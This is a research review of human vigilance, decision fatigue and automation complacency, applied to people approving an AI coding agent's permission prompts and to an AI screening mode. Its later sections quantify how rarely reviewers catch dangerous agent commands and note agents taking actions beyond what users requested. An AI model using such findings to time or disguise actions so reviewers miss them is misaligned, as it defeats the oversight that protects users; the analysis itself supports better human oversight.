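In the laboratory, people usually do become less accurate over time, at least when they have to watch for something rare and brief. In Norman Mackworth's clock experiments, Royal Air Force observers detected 10 to 15% fewer of the clock hand's double-length jumps after half an hour, and detections then fell more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on drivers supervising partly automated cars, reports that performance on vigilance tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and levels off over the next 30 to 90.

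Most of this loss seems to come from a stricter criterion, but sensitivity also falls when people have to compare each event with a standard held in memory and events come at about 24 a minute or more. At 24 a minute, a reviewer would have two and a half seconds per proposal.

### Two hours of supervising drones

Mackworth's observers had no machine making suggestions. In an experiment at the University of Central Florida, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours and had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change each of the automation's recommendations. In one task, the automation marked suspected enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. In an easier one, it suggested how many green diamonds were on a map. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% for the rest.

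With the less reliable automation, accuracy on the tank task held up fairly well for 45 minutes and then fell for an hour, to about two standard deviations below its starting level. It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable automation, the drop was about half as deep and ended sooner. On the diamond task, accuracy in the second hour was mostly close to its starting level.

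None of the students rested before the final recovery. They could see the drones nearing the end of their routes, so the recovery was probably a last burst of effort. A rule that only counts decisions can't produce such a recovery. The recovery also suggests that after an hour and three-quarters the students could still do the task but had stopped trying as hard. Some of the swings may have come from the images, since each student saw only seven to nine of each kind per quarter-hour.

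On the tank task, students agreed with the automation less often as time went on, especially when it was unreliable. The experimenters had expected them to agree more often as they tired. At first the students agreed more often than the automation's accuracy warranted, but by the end they agreed less often than it warranted. A simulation in which reliance grows with every approval would get the direction of change wrong here. But even the better automation was wrong about 13% of the time, which gave the students far more reminders to distrust it than they would get from a machine that errs once in a thousand cases.

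### More than a million mammograms

Breast screening is one of the few real jobs in which researchers can check a long run of decisions against later outcomes. In England, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, in batches of about 35 women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned the second reader to go through each batch in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, opposite orders should help, because the two readers would be least accurate on different women. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group.

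That comparison is a weak test of whether individual readers decline. Suppose each reader's chance of missing a cancer rises steadily by 20 percentage points over a batch, and the two readers' misses are independent. Reversing one reader's order would then save less than 1% of cancers, or about 0.07 per thousand women. The trial's margin of error runs from 0.2 per thousand fewer to 0.4 per thousand more. (The benefit would be larger if tired readers tended to miss the same cancers.)

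Results by position in the batch give more direct evidence. The odds that a reader found a cancer were almost the same on the 40th case as on the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). A 7% fall in the odds is possible, but a much larger one is unlikely. Meanwhile, the share of women the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to follow readers for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. For most readers, that meant more than two hours of work. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. Detection did not decline significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% on the first case to 3.24% on the 200th, and the average time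 per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms, so overall accuracy rose. Recalls also fell when readers took the same batches in reverse, so the fall isn't due to suspicious cases coming first.

A finding of "no significant decline" does not rule out a small one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases and 8% over 200. The confidence interval at 200 cases runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. They contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. The two estimates are very close, and the main difference is that only the Norwegian one was statistically significant.

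If a reader starts by catching 80% of cancers, an 8% fall over 200 cases is a loss of about six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' simulated expert loses 20 to 40 points on colon slides in a session half as long.

The loss, if there is one, looks like a shift in criterion. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers became more reluctant to recall while *d′* stayed about the same. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women at the start of the working day, compared with 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If *d′* is constant, the signal-detection formula implies that a reader who caught 80% of cancers at the start would later catch about 76%, a relative fall of 5%, which is about the size that both the English and Norwegian figures suggest.

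Breaks partly undo the shift. After at least eight hours away, readers initially recalled about 5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.7% when shorter breaks are included. The clearest effect of a break was to increase false alarms again, which a simulation would miss if it assumed that breaks restore accuracy.

Accuracy may still fall during long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. Across 8,062 cases, their preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final ones in 1% of cases from earlier in the shift and 2% from the last two hours, so the rate doubled but rose by only one percentage point. In a much larger study, of 2,922,377 examinations, major discrepancies were also more common late in shifts and on longer or busier ones. The screening readers could stop when they liked, so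 their results don't rule out a decline in people who have to keep going.

### Judges, nurses and army doctors

Claims about "decision fatigue", the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse, often rest on the order in which people handled their cases. The best-known example is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts that the share of favourable rulings in that study fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and returned to 65% after a food break.

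Glöckner replied by simulating a judge who never gets tired or hungry. As Collins explains in *The "effect is too large" heuristic*, favourable rulings take longer, and the judge breaks early if the next case looks too long for the time left. Suppose refusals take 5 minutes, favourable rulings take 15, and lunch is in 10 minutes. The judge can fit in a refusal but will leave a likely release until after lunch. The last rulings before the break are then all refusals, and the first one after it is favourable, although the judge has applied the same standard throughout. Collins reports that the simulation produced an effect similar in size to the original.

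Lakens (2017) argues in *Impossibly hungry judges* that the reported effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) is more cautious, noting that Glöckner's simulation doesn't settle the matter. The simulation shows that case order can imitate fatigue, but it can't show that this happened on the parole boards.

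An approval log could mislead in the same way. If reviewers save doubtful proposals until after a coffee break, the log will show a run of quick approvals before the break and more rejections after it. A fatigue curve would fit that log even if every decision was correct.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying a job in which workers can't choose their cases. They collected 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, answered by 174 nurses, and fixed their analysis before seeing the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside colleagues who have just started, and both groups take calls from the same pool of patients. The nurses finishing their shift had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while those starting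 had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint. They tested both predictions on the shift overlap and again on busy runs of calls before and after breaks. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

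This is strong evidence against a general drift towards easy or cautious choices, but it doesn't show whether the nurses' ratings were accurate. Tired nurses who made more mistakes in both directions could have produced the same averages. The caseload was also light compared with that of an approval queue. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be about 98% reliable after 26 cases.

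Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, studied 2,012,297 appointments with 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics and reached the opposite conclusion. The doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of appointments at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Earlier researchers had found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics for colds and similar infections as they tire, but in this study neither those prescriptions nor X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend.

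Gutman and colleagues attribute the drop in sick leave to decision fatigue, but the patients may differ by time of day. Soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing, and those who come at four o'clock have little of the working day left to be excused from. Andersson and colleagues had seen that comparing times of day can mislead. In an earlier set of 203,100 calls, it gave a pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but the overlap and break comparisons showed no good evidence of it.

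Studies of financial forecasts come closer to measuring accuracy, because analysts' predictions can be checked against companies' actual earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day. But analysts choose the order of their forecasts and may leave the companies they know or care least about until last, which could also explain the decline.

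### Rare errors are hard to catch from the first case

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, but their sensitivity, measured by *d′*, doesn't change.

A shift in criterion makes sense for anyone who mainly wants to be right. The table shows the detection rate for Reviewer A from the first section (*d′* = 2.56) if this reviewer picks the criterion that gives the most correct decisions.

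| Share of proposals that are wrong | Detection rate | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling the cases apart in every row. Real people may not shift this far, and the best criterion also depends on how bad a miss is. If approving a wrong proposal is 50 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best criterion in the last row gives a detection rate of 84%.

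The effect matters when a modeller chooses the starting accuracy. A reviewer could catch 90% of the errors in a test where half the proposals are wrong, but far fewer on the job, where errors are rarer, even without being tired. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's test set count as dangerous, so a human trial on that set would probably overstate the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop in ordinary work.

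Low prevalence could also produce a decline over a session. A reviewer who starts the day half expecting errors and then sees 50 good proposals in a row may begin to skim and to want more evidence before objecting. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their readers, who searched for less time and became more reluctant to recall as they went on. If this happens in an approval queue, planting errors in it may help more than rest. In clock tests from the 1950s and 1960s, adding artificial signals that resembled the real ones reduced the vigilance decrement.

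### Which simulated curve comes closest?

Mackworth's results look most like exponential decay towards a floor. At one proposal a minute, most of the loss of accuracy usually seen in the laboratory would come in the first 15 proposals, while Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would not yet have lost any accuracy.

A delayed decline, such as Turan's rule or a sigmoid, fits the tank task better until the recovery at the end. A rule must include rest or motivation to reproduce that recovery.

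The cancer detection results are consistent with no decline or a very shallow one. For a reader who starts at 80%, the English and Norwegian estimates imply a loss of 0.0003 to 0.0004 per case. Turan's step of 0.02 is at least 50 times as large.

The recall rate falls by 0.67 percentage points over the first 40 cases and by only 0.30 over the next 60. This resembles exponential decay in the reader's willingness to say "recall", rather than in accuracy. It isn't clear whether the curve levels off, because the statistical model let the slope change only at the 20th and 40th cases.

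None of these studies supports a floor as low as Turan's 0.2. They don't establish a higher floor either, since the screening analysis stopped at 200 cases and the drone experiment at two hours. At most, they show that large losses weren't typical within those limits.

### Which of these tasks resemble an approval queue?

In Mackworth's task, an observer who looked away could miss the signal, and most of the time there was nothing to do. Someone who watches an automated system and steps in when it fails is in a similar position. McWilliams and Ward cite an automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, and attribute the resulting loss of vigilance to having too little to do. A reviewer who must approve each action has a different job, because every proposal stays on the screen until the reviewer answers.

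Reading mammograms shares that feature, along with very rare targets and serious consequences. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that their readers may have shown no vigilance decrement because they were motivated and set their own pace. They expect similar results mainly in other self-paced radiology and pathology work. But the readers are specialists who examine at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year, and each case has a second reader. A developer who approves commands between other tasks may have neither the training nor a second reviewer.

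Pace can matter even when people control the timing. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, some of whom worked for the usual 20 minutes while others could go on for up to an hour. The two groups caught similar shares of simulated threats overall, but detection fell over time when bags came at a high rate. A simulation could reproduce this by making the step depend on cases per minute, so that a backlog tires the reviewer faster than the same number of cases spread over a day.

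A person approving an AI agent's commands may have no deadline and see recommendations that are nearly always right. None of these studies tested that combination. In the drone experiment, the only one in which people approved or overruled a machine's recommendations, the machine was often wrong and its requests expired within seconds. The mammogram readers looked for rare targets with no such deadline, but they had no machine recommendations to review.

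## What do experiments show about complacency, and does fatigue add to it?

In the standard experiment on complacency, people supervise a machine while busy with other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The monitor's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed at a constant high or low level for some people and switched between levels every ten minutes for others.

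After about 20 minutes, people using a monitor with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. By then, the variable monitor had gone through both of its reliability levels once. When people only had to watch the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, and changes in the monitor's reliability made no difference.

The benefit of a monitor whose reliability varies is hard to reproduce with reliance rules that keep running totals of successes and failures. Suppose one machine is right 90% of the time, another 50%, and a third alternates between those rates (invented figures). With Guo and Yang's example weights, trust settles at 0.78 for the good machine, 0.29 for the poor one and about 0.48 for the alternating one. The average for the two constant machines is 0.53, so a simulation that based reliance on trust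 would have people check the alternating machine only slightly more than the constant ones on average. To produce a large difference, the rule has to respond to changes in reliability, for instance by cutting reliance whenever the recent error rate departs from the long-run average. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* does reproduce the effect of variable reliability.

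### Other work

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In a simulation, expertise might raise the detection rate for proposals that the operator checks, but it isn't a reason to set reliance to zero.

Eye-tracking studies support the link with attention. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so where operators were looking doesn't fully explain it.

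The attention formula given earlier, in which the chance of checking is *eV* / (*eV* + *B*), accounts for this well. If *B*, the pull of other work, is zero, the operator checks everything, however rarely the machine errs. People in the 1993 experiment came close to this when they had only one task. A rule that just counts approvals would still model them as becoming complacent. It would also treat a full-time reviewer and a programmer who approves commands between other jobs as equally complacent after the same number of approvals.

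When people have other work to do, they seem to check automation less if it is more reliable. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task by hand. A simulated operator should therefore probably rely somewhat even on unreliable automation.

These monitoring experiments mostly concern faults that the machine failed to report, so experiments with decision aids are more relevant to an approval queue.

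### The first wrong answer

In an experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid named the cause. For half the students, the aid also made the repair once they confirmed it, an arrangement close to an approval queue. The students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges and graphs, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to.

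The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over two sessions a week apart, and then a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis in the daytime accepted it. Whether students confirmed the repair or ordered it themselves made no detectable difference.

The seven people who missed the wrong diagnosis still looked at an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to verify it, while the nine who caught the error looked at all of them. The average across all 16 was about 83%, which seems high for a group in which nearly half made the mistake. Simulations usually treat a proposal as either checked or unchecked, but these results suggest that an operator can also check most of a proposal and miss the part that would have revealed the error.

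The seven had also been checking less over time, while the other nine stayed careful. If every simulated operator's reliance grew at the average rate, the simulation would describe neither group. It would also hide the practical option of finding the reviewers who are checking less and helping them.

Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to automation, and then how often they would monitor it in several hypothetical situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would monitor (*r* = −0.42, about 18% of the variance), but attitudes to using automation to reduce workload did not. Both measures are self-reports, so the correlation may only show that people who say they value monitoring also say they would do it.

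Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used the same life-support simulator with 49 people. When the aid gave correct advice, 89% of repair attempts were right. When it gave wrong advice for the first time, that fell to 17%. On the next fault the aid was unavailable, and 66% of attempts were right. Wrong advice therefore did much more harm than no advice, although people had more practice by the time they worked without the aid.

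If a simulation's starting accuracy comes from a test in which reviewers judge proposals without a recommendation, it could greatly overstate how well they do when a machine recommends the wrong answer with high confidence.

People also vary in how they react to a failure. Merritt and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all lost more trust after an error. A simulation could represent this by varying the weight that Guo and Yang's rule gives to failures between operators, so that one might check everything for a week after a mistake while another barely reacts.

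### Noticing that a machine has got worse

A rise in a machine's error rate from 10% to 15% is harder to notice than a single wrong answer, because the machine looks much the same as before on any given case. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how much worse a machine has to get before people say it has deteriorated.

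Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios in which they inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, usually 60 trials, they learned how reliable the aid was (75% or 90%). Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without any announcement. They verified each output and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid's overall reliability had dropped.

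Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the loss of reliability at which the chance of having pressed the button reaches 50%. After 40 trials it was about 10 points in both conditions. After 100 trials it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75%, and 4.6 for the one that started at 90%. (The thresholds after 20 trials, 18 and 16 points, are extrapolations, because nobody saw a loss of more than 10.)

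Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability makes people more inclined to dismiss errors as random. That sounds like complacency, but the threshold also depends on how often people press the button when nothing has changed. Their fitted curves give these chances of a report by trial 100 for a typical participant:

| Loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
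| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The threshold was lower for the 75% aid partly because people using it raised more false alarms. If reports of a five-point loss count as hits, *d′* is about 1.0 for people whose aid started at 75% and 1.5 for those whose aid started at 90%. People with the better aid were more reluctant to report a failure, but they were better at telling whether one had occurred.

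Part of the reason is statistical. A five-point loss raises the expected errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15 for the better aid and from 25 to 30 for the other, and the first increase is easier to distinguish from chance.

When a machine is very reliable, however, errors are so rare that even a careful reviewer needs many cases to notice a decline. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a reviewer would have to check more than 300 proposals for the change to be as clear as the rise from 10% to 15%. A reviewer who checks half the proposals would have to receive more than 600. The thresholds from this experiment may also be optimistic for real reviewers, because the participants knew to look for a decline.

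In another experiment, people's trust in a system fell over 300 trials even though its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose when reliability started at 70% instead. A rule that makes trust follow the system's current reliability would wrongly predict rising trust in the first group.

### How much checking is enough?

Researchers often infer complacency when someone misses an automation failure or responds to it slowly. Merritt and colleagues object that this is somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain.

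Misses can also have different causes. Under the product formula, a reviewer who accepts 30% of proposals unread and catches 80% of the errors in the rest has the same detection rate as one who reads everything and catches 56% of the errors. Only the first reviewer could be complacent, and the second might need training or a clearer display.

One reply is to measure checking directly, either with eye-tracking or, as the Berlin experimenters did, by recording which readings each student opened before ordering a repair. These records could show that a student had skipped some readings even when the aid was right and skipping them did no harm.

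But measuring how much people check doesn't establish how much they should check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to set that standard by scoring how people divide their attention, so researchers can identify an inefficient strategy without waiting for a failure.

Whether the students in the Berlin experiment count as complacent can depend on the standard used to judge them. Suppose that checking a diagnosis took ten seconds, about half the time they usually spent before ordering a repair. Checking all 37 diagnoses would have taken about six minutes. Accepting the one wrong diagnosis wasted a minute on a useless repair, plus the time needed to find the real fault. If the only aim was to save time, accepting everything may well have been sensible. But the experimenters had told the students to check, and in a real spacecraft a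 wrong diagnosis could do far more harm than a few minutes' delay.

### Tired people who checked more

In a simulation, a tired operator misses more than a rested one with the same experience, whether the simulation subtracts the effects of fatigue and complacency or multiplies them. The Berlin experiment tested this by having each student do one session in the daytime and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake.

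The students were clearly sleepier at night, averaging 4.67 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.44 by day, but they checked more. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92% by day, and spent 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. Of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis at night, only one accepted it, compared with seven of the 16 who received it by day.

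If fatigue had made the students worse at checking without changing their reliance, at least seven of the night group should have accepted the wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small, and each person saw only one wrong diagnosis, but if tiredness made no difference, a gap at least as large as one against seven would occur only about 4% of the time.

The extra care took more effort, by the students' own ratings, and interfered with another task, which was to click on an icon whenever it appeared. At night, their responses to the icon got slower as the session went on. When the experimenters took the aid away in the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated version struggled more at night than by day to find faults themselves.

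The experimenters explain this with the theory that tired people keep up their performance on the task they consider most important and do worse on others. They also suggest the students may have checked more to keep themselves awake, in which case the effect might disappear when people are already busy.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) gives some further evidence against simply adding the effects of fatigue and complacency. Participants looked for undersea threats with an aid that marked possible targets. Their detection accuracy held up despite fatigue, and they trusted the aid less. But they also became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's distrust of the aid doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement.

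The study by Clegg and colleagues was part of a NASA-funded project to predict how astronauts cope when automation fails. The project's model, CODDMAN, divides the job into monitoring the system and detecting, diagnosing and managing faults. The researchers tested people at either 5 a.m., near the low point of the body's daily rhythm, or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night.

Before the aid's first wrong answer, the 5 a.m. group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. The 5 a.m. group also did more diagnostic checks when the advice was wrong than when it had been right, while the 5 p.m. group did not. Clegg and colleagues describe this as an advantage for the early group, but the extra checks didn't lead to significantly more accurate repairs, so a modeller can't assume that more checking means more errors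 caught.

In the same project, 47 people performed four simultaneous tasks similar to those in the 1993 experiment. Time of day had no significant effect on steering, fuel management or radio messages, but people detected a red warning light 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and only 64% at 5 a.m. This drop appeared only when steering was difficult. The other two signals in the monitoring task showed no such drop, so the result needs repeating. It does fit the theory, because people generally rated monitoring as their lowest priority.

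If the theory is right, the effect of fatigue on review depends on whether review is the operator's main job. Take an invented operator who accepts 40% of proposals unread when rested and catches 90% of the errors in the rest, for a detection rate of 54%. Suppose fatigue lowers the 90% to 80%:

| Tired operator | Reliance | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance stays the same | 0.4 | 48% |
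| Review is the main job, so the operator checks more | 0.1 | 72% |
| Review is a side task, so the operator checks less | 0.6 | 32% |

A simulation with independent penalties can produce only the first row. The other rows require reliance to depend on fatigue, and the modeller has to choose whether fatigue raises or lowers it. The last row seems the most plausible for a programmer who is approving an agent's commands while trying to finish something else.

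### Can a sleepless night stand for 300 approvals?

Fatigue probably does not add to complacency, because people who have been awake for 20 hours know they are tired and can decide to be careful. Someone who has been clicking "approve" all afternoon may not notice that their attention has slipped, and so may have no reason to compensate.

The workload in these experiments was also light. The Berlin students handled 18 or 19 of the aid's diagnoses in two hours. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 wouldn't have started to tire after that many. Extra checking that is manageable for 18 faults might take too much effort for 300 proposals.

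Time of day and sleep loss also have different effects. Clegg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which working during the body's night tripled the harm done by sleep deprivation. The same analysis found that sleep loss harmed performance on complex tasks considerably less than on simple ones involving vigilance or quick reactions. Clegg and colleagues conclude that an early start without sleep loss was less of a strain than they had expected. Checking an unfamiliar command may be complex enough to hold a tired person's interest, but approving the hundredth routine file edit probably isn't.

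The most important difference is that after a long run of approvals, say 300, the reviewer has both done more work and seen the machine be right many more times. The Berlin experiment deliberately separated these effects by giving the day and night groups the same experience with the aid before it failed. It is good evidence about tiredness, but it can't show what happens when tiredness and familiarity grow together. They did grow together in the drone experiment described earlier, but the machine in that experiment was often wrong.

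## What do records of people approving AI actions show?

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. The requests are nearly always harmless, and the user can take as long as they like to respond. None of the experiments on drones, spacecraft and mammograms combined these two conditions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people review an AI agent's permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals.

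Only 143 users (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also put the commands through auto mode, in which a second AI program screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, and this rate didn't change with the length of the session, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones.

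With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by about two points either way. The 5% is less certain because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers it covers. If it covers 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

### Did the testers get worse?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose where in the session to put the command. Only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could be in the late group, and people who click quickly get through more prompts.

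Suppose half the testers are careful and catch a steady 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and catch a steady 5%. An early group with equal numbers of each catches 17%. If only the quick clickers reach 50 prompts, the late group catches 5%. This would produce the published curve without anyone getting worse. Such extreme sorting is unlikely, but a milder version could account for part of the fall.

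The report also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on. With a detection rate of 17%, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.93. If the false-alarm rate then fell to 0.5% as the detection rate fell to 5%, sensitivity would be the same, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to reject commands. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, sensitivity would have dropped to about 0.24.

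The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. That probably made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Their background is unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a command line could miss a dangerous command even while paying full attention.

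Anthropic published the study a week before it began making auto mode the default, and used the results to justify the change. That is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The screening program then missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode would therefore be a regression only if a careful reviewer caught more than about 83% of such actions, far more than the testers caught.

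### The measured values beside the assumed ones

The testers' early detection rate of 17% is lower than the 20% that Turan assigns to a completely exhausted reviewer.

| | Turan's reviewer, capacity 25 | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the start | 100% | About 17% |
| Detection rate after 50 or more decisions | 50%, falling to 20% | About 5% |
| Loss per decision | 2 points, after the first 25 | About 0.24 points |
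| Share of the starting rate lost | 50% to 80% | About 70% |

Dividing the 12-point fall by 50 prompts gives a loss of about 0.24 points per decision. This is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the average position of the dangerous command in either group. On this estimate, Turan's step of 0.02, or two points per decision, is about eight times too steep. But a reviewer who starts at 17% can't fall far, and would reach zero by the ninth decision at Turan's rate.

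The two declines are similar as a share of the starting rate. Multiplying Turan's curve by 0.17 gives an average detection rate of about 4% between the 50th and 100th decisions, close to the 5% that Anthropic measured. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that a rested reviewer catches everything than against the idea that reviewers get worse over time.

Two points don't confirm the shape of Turan's curve, because many curves can pass through both. For example, a reviewer's detection rate would also fall from 17% to 5% in 50 prompts if it decayed exponentially from the first prompt, losing 2.4% of its remaining value each time.

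The reviewer's starting catch rate greatly affects what a simulation recommends. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions at first, and this rate falls in a straight line to 5% over 50 decisions and then stays there. On Turan's test set, using the earlier estimate of which actions the guard escalates, this reviewer lets through 92.0% of dangerous actions when reviewing 90 actions and 92.6% when reviewing all 125. With Turan's own values, the same formula gives 43% and 52%. Escalating everything is still slightly worse for this reviewer, but by less than one of the 83 dangerous actions. Rest would also help much less, since even a fully recovered reviewer would miss 83% of dangerous actions.

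This calculation probably underestimates the reviewer on that test set, where dangerous actions are common. A reviewer who saw several dangerous commands in the first few minutes would presumably start reading more carefully. Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens of ordinary prompts, so the low-prevalence effect may explain part of their low detection rate.

The study is also relevant to designs in which a person backs up a screening program. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If people and programs tend to miss the same commands, a simulation that treats their errors as independent will overstate how much adding a person helps.

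### Why the starting value varies so much

In another recent experiment, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and wrongly blocked about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

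These actions were unrequested rather than clearly dangerous, and they made up 39% of the queue, so the result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Within the same short session, participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time. A simulation that gives reviewers the same starting accuracy for every proposal would miss this variation.

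Another 44 people in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so a shorter queue with a higher share of bad proposals didn't make people noticeably better at catching them. This is consistent with Turan's formula, because neither 10 nor 18 reviews would tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The low-prevalence effect, however, would predict better detection in the shorter queue.

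The design of the approval screen may also affect people's decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies actions that are harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. It compares a plain log with a screen that arranges the same evidence around the consequences of the next action. People using that screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, but the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

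Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even a rested reviewer can't detect harmful code from the prompt alone, so the starting detection rate for such commands should be close to zero.

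### What approval rates leave out

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its earlier post gave a figure of 93%. These figures don't measure how often users catch dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

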